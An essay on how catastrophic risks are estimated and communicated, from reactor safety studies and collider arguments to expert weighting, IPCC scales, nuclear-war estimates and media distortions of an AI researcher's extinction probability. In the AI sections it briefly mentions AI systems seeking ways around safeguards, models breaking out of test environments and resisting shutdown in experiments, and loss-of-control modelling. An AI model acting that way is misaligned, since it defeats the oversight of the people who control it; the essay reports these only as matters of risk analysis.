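The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two American plants and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared reactors with other dangers and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill a thousand people, with a chance of one in a million per year.

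The Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and worth using more widely. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure the study had "greatly understated" how uncertain they were. One difficulty was that a single cause could disable several safety systems at once, as happened in March 1975, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

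In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a stuck valve and got worse through operators' mistakes. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small coolant leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so the accident improved the method's reputation.

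Nuclear engineers kept using event and fault trees but changed how they presented the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of five American nuclear plants gave ranges for its results and used formal expert judgement where data were lacking. Regulators now use such models mostly to find a plant's weak points and compare possible repairs, and they combine the results with other safety rules.

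The operating record allows a rough check on the original estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three accidents with melted cores, counting Fukushima's three reactors as one. At the estimated rate, the expected number was about 0.7, and the chance of three or more was only about 4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. But at Fukushima a tsunami flooded the backup generators, which is the kind of shared cause of failure that is easy to underestimate. The original estimate was probably too low, but only by a factor of a few.

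### Risk assessment for AI

Several groups are trying to adapt these methods to AI. The hardest step is dividing the system into parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can split a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but can't split a neural network that way. They compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Unlike a pump, an AI system might also look for ways around its safeguards.

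Under their framework, assessors therefore trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm in society, and place the likelihood of each harm in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, instead of giving a single figure. This seems a sensible answer to the charge of false precision. But assessors must still choose the band, and for a risk without precedent they have to rely mostly on judgement.

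The most detailed attempt so far deals with cyberattacks, where there are at least some records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack. For each, they estimated the yearly damage as:

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI, using case studies and reports on past attacks. For one of the nine types, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change as AI got better at standard hacking tests. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements, and answered again. For the other eight types, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. In the resulting estimates, the AI of the time increased the expected damage for seven of the nine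 types. Because the four factors are multiplied together, if AI raised each by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, and this benefit is also the best argument for Carlsmith's six steps.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the remaining obstacles to modelling AI risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the connections is hard because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Using language models as experts is also circular, because it relies on the technology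 whose risks are being estimated.

The larger problem is that the results are hard to check. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the catastrophes in models of AI risk haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but show that the same precaution would reduce it most, which may be enough for someone deciding what to do next.

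Any list of scenarios will leave some out, so participants thought that many current models in effect give a lower limit on the risk. A lower limit can show that a danger is serious enough to act on, but not that a system is safe, which a company needs to know before releasing it. Models of loss of control are likely to leave out the most, because there is no standard catalogue of the ways it could happen, as there is for cyberattacks.

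### Particle colliders and flawed arguments

In 1999, before a new collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had no record of such a disaster to draw on, so they looked for places where similar collisions happen naturally. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, some of them at comparable energies, and the Moon's survival is evidence that such collisions are not dangerous.

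Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used arguments of this type to put the chance of disaster during ten years of running the collider at less than one in 50 million. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since they had no reason to think the true chance was above zero. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that the limit was still too high to be reassuring. With six billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that expected death toll.

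The Earth's survival does not by itself show that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if one had destroyed it. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster struck. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that natural disasters of this sort happen to a planet less than once every billion years.

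Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg identified a more general difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An argument that the risk is tiny might contain a mistake, and the chance of that may be far larger than the risk the argument gives. If A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(disaster | A) + P(not A) × P(disaster | not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in 50 million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, 50 times the calculated risk. Improving the calculation wouldn't help much, but a second, independent argument would, because both arguments would have to fail.

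Experts can make mistaken assumptions even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it reacted, and the yield was 15 megatons.

The possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong counts against extreme confidence in either direction, so it applies to Yampolskiy's 99.99% for doom as much as to LeCun's near-zero. If there is a 1% chance that Yampolskiy's reasoning is wrong, and a 50% chance of survival if it is, humanity's chance of surviving is at least 0.5%, about 50 times the 0.01% his estimate implies.

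Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson. They quote a similar warning from Bostrom, agree with it, and add that it guarantees that forecasts will be guesses, because no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. They are mostly right. There is some evidence about how often published arguments fail, such as the rate at which journals retract papers, but hardly any about what would happen if a particular argument failed. This doesn't matter much in the collider case, because several independent arguments all conclude that the risk is negligible. The arguments about AI reach conflicting conclusions, so any estimate of the risk depends heavily on which of them are wrong. There is also no natural evidence about AI comparable to the cosmic-ray collisions that support the case for collider safety.

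### Testing the experts first

When data are lacking, scientists in many fields ask experts for estimates, and some test the experts first. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for an unknown quantity, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. The experts also answer test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know or will soon know the answers.

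Over many test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find that 5% of the true answers fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high ones, and 5% above the high value. With N questions, the method measures how far an expert's results depart from this pattern using:

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

Here s is the share of answers that fell into each of the four intervals, and p is the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. The table shows three imaginary experts who each answer 20 questions.

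| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Kim | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | About 0.1 |
| Jon | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | About 0.000001 |

Jon's ranges were much too narrow, since 12 of the 20 answers fell outside them. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving enormous ranges. People with very poor calibration usually get no weight. If all three gave equally narrow ranges, Ines would get about ten times as much weight as Kim, and Jon would get none.

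Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, used the method in a 2019 study of how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Computer models handle the collapse of ice sheets poorly, so the researchers tested 22 specialists and combined their weighted answers. After adding other causes of sea-level rise, they estimated that 5°C of warming would raise the sea by about 1.1 metres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than about 2.4 metres. The range in the latest major climate assessment at the time went up to just under one metre.

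Nobody can check the 2100 figure for a long time, so the case for it depends on the test questions. Critics have asked whether experts who do well on one set of questions also do well on another. Cooke and a colleague tested this on past studies by scoring experts on some of the test questions and using those scores to weight their answers to the rest. The weighted answers did better than simple averages in most cases.

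Test questions for AI researchers would be easy to write, but weighting the researchers by their scores might not improve estimates of catastrophe much. In the XPT, accuracy on short-term questions had no meaningful link to estimates of long-term risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would have had no predictable effect on the group's answer. AI experts also disagree about whether the dangerous process exists at all, whereas ice specialists agree about the basic physics and are mostly unsure how fast it will act.

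### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales to summarise the views of thousands of scientists. The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and describes how well supported a finding is, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. When authors give a likelihood without high or very high confidence in it, the IPCC asks them to say so. Using both scales separates likelihood from confidence, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend for intelligence analysts.

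The IPCC's 2021 report gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise by 2100, reaching about one metre if emissions are very high. It also said, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres, a possibility Bamber's experts had put numbers on, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. So even an organisation with an official scale for probabilities hedged about a poorly understood disaster. Its hedge was still far more useful than "we can't rule out a catastrophe", because it specified how large the rise might be, by when and with what emissions.

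The *International AI Safety Report* could adopt the same two scales. It would probably have to rate confidence about loss of control as low, since the evidence is limited and experts disagree sharply. It might then reasonably omit a likelihood, but readers would know why. The likelihood scale would need changing, because its lowest category covers everything up to 1%. LeCun's 0.01% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the second is 38 times the first.

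### Hellman's estimate for nuclear war

Nuclear war resembles an AI catastrophe more than rising seas do, because it depends on what a few people decide under pressure. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, tried to estimate its probability in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He broke the disaster into stages, as reactor engineers do, and considered only one route to war, a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

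| Stage | Hellman's estimate |
|---|---|
| An event that could start such a crisis | 3 in 50 years, or 6% a year |
| It grows into a crisis like that of 1962 | 1 in 3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. If the rate stayed the same for a century, the total chance would be between 2% and 39%. Hellman argued that even the low end was far higher than anybody would accept for a nuclear power plant. He wanted a much larger group of experts to study the question properly.

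The estimates for the first two stages come from limited historical data. There has been only one Cuban missile crisis, and one event in 50 years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every nine years to one every 2,000. The estimates for the last two stages are judgements, because no crisis between nuclear powers has led to nuclear use. Critics also object to treating the risk as constant, because leaders, weapons and warning systems keep changing. James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University, who has reviewed the main ways of estimating the risk of nuclear war, doubts that any of them is adequate alone.

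Hellman's estimate is probably the closest match in another field to Carlsmith's for AI. Both men multiply estimates for a short chain of stages, and both get a range too wide to settle much except whether the problem deserves attention. Hellman could start from real near misses. AI researchers have so far seen models break out of test environments and resist being shut down in experiments, but nothing that brought the world as close to disaster as the Cuban missile crisis did in October 1962.

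### The Lancet Commission's two tiers

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a ranking of 17 threats to human health this century. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, describes the ranking as a pyramid. The two threats at the top, those with "extinction potential", are the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The 15 below them include obesity, air pollution and natural pandemics.

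The commission ranked the 15 by the number of healthy years of life that better policies could save between now and 2100. Obesity comes first, at 23.1 billion years, and each of the others exceeds one billion. People lost about half a billion healthy years to the COVID-19 pandemic. These figures come from models built on a lot of medical data.

The commission uses probabilities for the top tier, but it didn't calculate the ones for AI. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission had no historical record to model, so it borrowed the XPT's medians for extinction by 2100, which were about 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. At the launch, co-chair Natalia Kanem described the risk of extinction from the two threats only as "non-zero".

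The borrowed figures cover more than the commission's category of malicious use, because the tournament's participants estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI in any way, including by systems that nobody controls. The figures also date from 2022, before the fast AI progress that participants failed to predict.

Because extinction has a separate tier, the commission does not have to compare it directly with obesity, but a rough comparison is possible. If AI killed everyone in 2060, when about ten billion people may be alive, the world would have lost about 400 billion years of life by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.4% chance of that gives an expected loss of 1.6 billion years, which would only just qualify AI for the list of major threats. The experts' 3% gives 12 billion years, which would still rank below obesity. This leaves out everyone who might have lived after 2100, and the loss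 of those lives is the main reason many people consider extinction uniquely bad.

The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to cause extinction this century. It also left out "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which some scientists fear could spread unchecked by natural defences. Dockrill reports that nobody has created such organisms yet and that the commission thought it was too early to quantify the danger. The same could be said of an AI able to kill everyone, but published estimates of that risk already existed for the commission to use.

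## How listeners misread numbers and hedges

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right and added a figure: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Marcus (2026) reproduces both posts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

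Coxon was writing about the years up to roughly 2030, and Hubinger about the years up to 2036. Both used the word "decade", and within days some reporters and commentators were treating the two claims as one.

### How the claim changed as it spread

The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and credits both to Coxon, although the article quotes Hubinger correctly. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributes Hubinger's date to Coxon and calls Coxon a safety researcher, although Coxon had worked on training models, not on safety. The engineer Bryan Cantrill got the date right but thought Coxon had claimed the 10% and Hubinger had then agreed (Cantrill, 2026, *The contagion of fear*). The journalist Amanda Shendruk quoted Hubinger exactly, but a few lines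 later described the figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030 (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

Changing the date makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably thinks the risk in those early years is even lower. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about what the technology might soon become.

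Other changes were smaller. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" and added that the figure applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. If Hubinger had meant to include that condition, and also saw a 50% chance of safeguards that would remove the danger, his overall estimate would have been half as high. Fox Business ran an accurate headline but wrote in its page title that a senior Anthropic official "admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent" (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). The word "admits" presents Hubinger's personal opinion as a fact.

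Nobody seems to have counted how common these mistakes were, and some outlets, including Fortune, correctly separated the two men's statements. The mistaken accounts nearly always kept the "10%" but often dropped the date, the speaker, the "more than" and the "I personally think".

### What the critics heard

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, didn't know where the 10% had come from and told CTV News that it felt like a number "thrown out for effect". Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. There is no evidence that Hubinger was insincere, and in the same post he conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

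Daley disagreed with the estimate but didn't dismiss the danger. According to Vennavally-Rao, he said Coxon was close to the frontier of the technology and was "expressing reasonable concerns". He also wants governments to think seriously about regulation. Someone who saw only his remark about the number could easily conclude that he thinks there is nothing to worry about.

Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He points out that epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology during the Covid pandemic, while nobody has anything similar for AI extinction. He accepts that technical people can usefully put probabilities on their beliefs to compare them, but he objects to doing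 so in front of an audience that doesn't know the convention. He recommends warning people without a number.

This is Goulding's point about the technical manual, applied to an audience of millions, and it is a good one. But Gold goes too far when he says the number has no evidence behind it. Hubinger studies how AI systems misbehave for a living, and he gave the lack of a plan as a reason for his worry. That is some evidence, though nobody could calculate 10% from it.

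Leaving out the number also probably would not have kept people calm. Coxon's post had no number and drew nearly 160 million views in two days. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad "in the next few years", also without a probability. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Marks and Hubinger together and was equally appalled by both (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*).

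Shendruk called Hubinger's estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a well-known expert's p(doom) has no data behind it and gets its authority from the expert's reputation, and that combining many such numbers produces another baseless one. Her claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's is too sweeping, because the experts in the XPT beat the educated public on its short-term questions, though that advantage may not extend to forecasts of extinction.

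Cantrill restated the figure for parents of newborns as a supposedly greater than 10% chance that AI will kill their child before middle school. He thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence. His restatement is accurate and probably conveys the meaning of Hubinger's post better than the percentage did. It also shows why people outside AI companies were so shocked. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but in ordinary life hardly anyone would accept a 10% risk of death from a plane or a drug.

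### How the two sides misunderstand each other

Suppose Nora, who works on AI safety, tells Omar, a statistician, that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Omar is used to percentages that come from a count or a model, so he assumes hers does too. When he learns that it doesn't, he concludes she is either careless or trying to impress people. He may also think she is very sure of herself, because she said 10% and not "somewhere between 1% and 40%".

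Omar answers that there is no basis for an estimate. Nora is used to colleagues who give numbers even for things they know little about. She assumes that anyone who took the danger seriously would at least say "more than 1%", so she decides that he either thinks the risk is close to zero or has a number in mind and doesn't want to defend it.

Nora and Omar could both be wrong about each other. Nora may be so unsure of her 10% estimate that she could halve it after reading one good paper, and Omar may lie awake worrying about AI. They might even want the same laws.

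In September, Newport seems to have made a mistake like Omar's when he wrote that Anthropic's staff believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction that they "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". Hubinger's "over 10%" is consistent with a belief that humanity will probably survive, so it doesn't justify "likely". Newport may have been thinking of the missing alignment plan rather than the probability, but a reader who knew only his summary would expect Hubinger's estimate to be above 50%.

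Nora's mistake is harder to find in public, partly because people may give no number for almost any reason. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, replied to Hubinger that he didn't know his own probabilities for literal extinction. He then called the pace of AI "frankly terrifying" and said humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Anyone who took his lack of a number to mean that he saw little danger would have been wrong.

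Sometimes, though, the suspicion is correct. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert called estimating the chance of annihilation "useless", and in the same paragraph put the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing" (Lambert, 2026, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*). He does think AI could cause disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and that their probability is worth debating. Some people who say that nobody can estimate the risk are frightened, while others think extinction is practically impossible, and listeners can't tell which without asking.

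Listeners can also drop a speaker's hedge. Zeteo reported that Hinton had called Hubinger's 10% a reasonable estimate, when he had said only that he wouldn't call it unreasonable. The report also left out his warning about all such estimates.

### An optimist at 15%

A word and a number can give opposite impressions of the same belief. In November 2023, the hosts of a *New York Times* technology podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). She said she had to stay an optimist and put it at about 15%.

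A 15% estimate is fairly low compared with Yudkowsky's estimate or Hinton's own impression. But most people have never heard those figures and would not call a roughly one in seven chance of catastrophe optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected that label when an official, Khan, used it.

The head of the agency said she was optimistic about AI risk and gave a probability of 15%. Readers told only that she was optimistic would probably have guessed a much lower number, while those told only the number might have thought she was terrified. Her answer makes sense only with both parts and some knowledge of what other people were saying. It was also a quick reply on a podcast, so it should not be treated as a regulator's considered view.

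### What people hear in words like "serious possibility"

Governments discovered long ago that hedges can hide large disagreements. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office responsible, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he personally had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

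Kent then asked the other members of the board what probability they had in mind when they approved the estimate. One had been thinking of 20%, another of 80%, and the rest of something in between, but they hadn't realised that they disagreed. In odds, that range runs from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, a factor of 16.

This was an informal poll of a few colleagues about one phrase, so it can't show how often such disagreements occur. But any group that writes by consensus could have the same problem. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* might disagree just as widely about what they meant by a "modest-likelihood risk".

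Kent tried to fix the problem by tying phrases to numbers, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. The IPCC does much the same with its likelihood scale. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were consistently too close to 50%. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" for a chance below 10%, but readers tended to give a lower figure for the first and a higher one for the second.

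Readers' interpretations also varied with their political ideology and what they already believed about climate change. This is a serious weakness in a hedge, because people can hear what they expect to hear. A reader who already fears AI might take "we can't rule out a catastrophe" as confirmation that one is coming, while a sceptic might take it as an admission that there is no evidence.

In a larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and his colleagues tested more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Some readers could consult the IPCC's official table of terms. Others saw the numerical range next to the term in each sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". Both groups took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but the error was smaller among those who saw the range in the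 sentence.

Given this finding, a scientist who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% and tries to reassure people by calling it "very unlikely" may leave them with a much higher figure in mind. However, the IPCC's sentences describe an official body's findings on climate, so people might not interpret a single researcher's remarks about AI the same way.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

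Experts might leave out their uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain.

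People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly among those who read about the uncertainty in words. People who saw a range trusted the figure about as much as those who saw no uncertainty.

These results suggest that Hubinger could have added a range to his estimate without losing much credibility. But the comparison is loose, because an unemployment figure is an estimate of something that has already happened, and a statistical office has a method for working out how far off it might be. A range around a p(doom) is as much a judgement as the p(doom) itself, and readers who knew that might react differently.

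Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons studied forecasts, which are closer to the case of AI. For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), they ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, such as sports games, before making their own predictions. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mark down those who gave a probability or a range, or said that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who claimed to know the answer.

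Listeners seem to dislike advisers who lack confidence, but not forecasts that leave room for doubt. This puts academics who hedge at a disadvantage. Gowers, who says he is far too uncertain to argue for a position, sounds like an adviser who lacks confidence. Someone who says "I'd put it at 10%" sounds like a confident adviser with an uncertain forecast, even if they know no more than Gowers does.

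Safety researchers seem right to take this as a reason to use numbers, since audiences will accept them. Their critics also seem right to worry, because it suggests that a guess gains respect when somebody phrases it as a percentage, as Gold and Shendruk complain. But the experiments measured how much people liked the advice. They also used sports predictions, where the audience soon learns whether an adviser was any good, unlike with a forecast of extinction.

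### What officials do when they see a number

Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested another fear, that precise figures make officials overconfident, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions about risky actions, describing the chances to some in numbers and to others in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering further information first.

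Critics of precise probabilities had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people are more likely to remember that a plan could fail when they read a number than when they read a phrase such as "likely to succeed". A p(doom) wouldn't necessarily make officials more cautious about AI, because they disagree about whether building superintelligence or banning it is riskier.

The same paper also found that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. A number can therefore help the person who receives it while harming the judgement of the person who produces it. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's advice against forcing intuitions into figures, although the authors think training could correct the problem.

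### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether machine learning researchers and safety researchers misread each other. Budescu's readers were members of the public, Friedman's participants worked in national security, and Field surveyed AI experts about what they knew and believed, not about how they interpreted one another's statements. The story of Nora and Omar fits some of what people wrote in September 2026, but we can only guess how common such misunderstandings are.

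Researchers could easily check whether the two groups interpret such statements differently. They could show both groups "I put the risk at 10%" and "there is no basis for an estimate", then ask what the speaker believes, how the speaker arrived at it and how much new evidence would change it. If the groups gave similar answers, misunderstanding would not explain their dispute.

### A statement that is harder to misread

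Hubinger's post gave the event, a period and a minimum probability in very few words, which is more than many statements about AI risk do. Lambert, who thinks such estimates are useless, still praised him for being clear that he meant killing all humans. The post didn't say how firmly Hubinger held the estimate or how he had arrived at it, and "within the next decade" turned out to be easy to confuse with "by the end of the decade". A fuller version might read:

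> I guess there's about a 12% chance that AI will kill every human being by September 2036, allowing for the efforts I expect people to make to prevent it. I have low confidence in that number. I think an informed person could reasonably say anything from 1% to 40%, and a year of good research could change my estimate a lot in either direction. It's a judgement, not a calculation from data or a model, and I base it mainly on my expectation that AI will soon be able to improve itself and on the fact that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

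The event, the lack of a plan and the worry about self-improvement come from Hubinger's own posts. The 12%, the range, the low confidence and the allowance for prevention are invented, since he hasn't published them. He might be much more confident than this, or his real figure might be 30%, which is also "over 10%".

The rewritten version should help with both mistakes Omar might make, because he can see that Nora's 10% is a judgement and that she doesn't hold it firmly. He may still think she shouldn't give a number, but he would be objecting to her actual view. The rewritten version should also help reporters, because a calendar date is harder to confuse with somebody else's.

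Most people would never see the full estimate. The post that started the argument had room for one memorable figure, and a headline writer would shorten the full version to "12% chance AI kills everyone". The words "my own guess" and the date are therefore in the same sentence as the probability, where they are most likely to be quoted with it.

An academic who doesn't want to give a figure can also guard against Nora's mistake by saying, "I don't think anyone can justify a probability for this. I'm not saying that the risk is small, and I'd support independent testing of the most powerful models now." The support for testing matters most, because it lets listeners judge how seriously the speaker takes the danger.

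## How governments and AI companies use risk estimates

An official who understands what Hubinger meant by "over 10%" still has to work out whether it should change any decision. The usual method is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average.

Suppose the US government is considering three measures to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. When US agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of all of the roughly 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented. The last three columns show what each measure would be worth if the risk were 0.01%, 1% or 10%.

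| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth at 0.01% | Worth at 1% | Worth at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of powerful models | $10 billion | 10% | $34 billion | $3.4 trillion | $34 trillion |
| A long pause in development | $5 trillion | 50% | $170 billion | $17 trillion | $170 trillion |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | $100 trillion | 90% | $306 billion | $30.6 trillion | $306 trillion |

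Testing is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.003%, the pause if it is above about 0.3%, and the ban if it is above about 3.3%. Testing is therefore justified at all three estimates, the pause only at 1% and 10%, and the ban only at 10%. These choices are the same whether the true risk is 10% or 20%, but they depend heavily on whether LeCun is right or Hinton and Bengio are.

How well a policy works can matter as much as the size of the risk. If the pause removed only a hundredth of the risk instead of half, it wouldn't be worth $5 trillion even if the risk were 10%. An overall p(doom) doesn't include how much a policy would reduce the risk, which is why critics ask for estimates of the risk under different policies.

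The $10 million figure is also uncertain here. Economists derive it largely from the extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous jobs, and nobody knows whether it applies to a risk that threatens everyone at once.

### Pascal's wager

The example counts only Americans alive now. If future people count too, the stakes become so large that almost any probability seems to justify action. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

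In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because they might gain eternal happiness. One problem with such arguments is that they can be used to support too many causes. Somebody could claim a one in a billion chance that AI safety rules will lead to extinction, perhaps by helping a tyrant, and the same enormous stakes would then count against the rules.

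People who worry about AI usually reply that several per cent is not a tiny probability. Families insure their houses against fire, which is much less likely than 5% in any given year, and nobody accuses them of falling for Pascal's wager. This reply is good within limits. In the example above, the pause is worthwhile at a 1% probability even without counting future people.

But the reply assumes that the risk really is several per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications, including far more spending on safety and perhaps a halt to AI development, so they demand much better support for the 1%. The Pascal objection is therefore strong against somebody who wants to act on a risk they put at one in a billion, but the dispute with somebody who says 5% is about whether the estimate is any good.

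### How much risk economists would accept

A pause also has a cost in lost growth, and some economists have tried to work out how much danger that growth is worth. Charles Jones of Stanford sets out a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but every year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses when to stop. It should do so once another year's growth is no longer worth another year's danger, which happens when:

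value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Jones puts the left side at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the two sides become equal after 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction.

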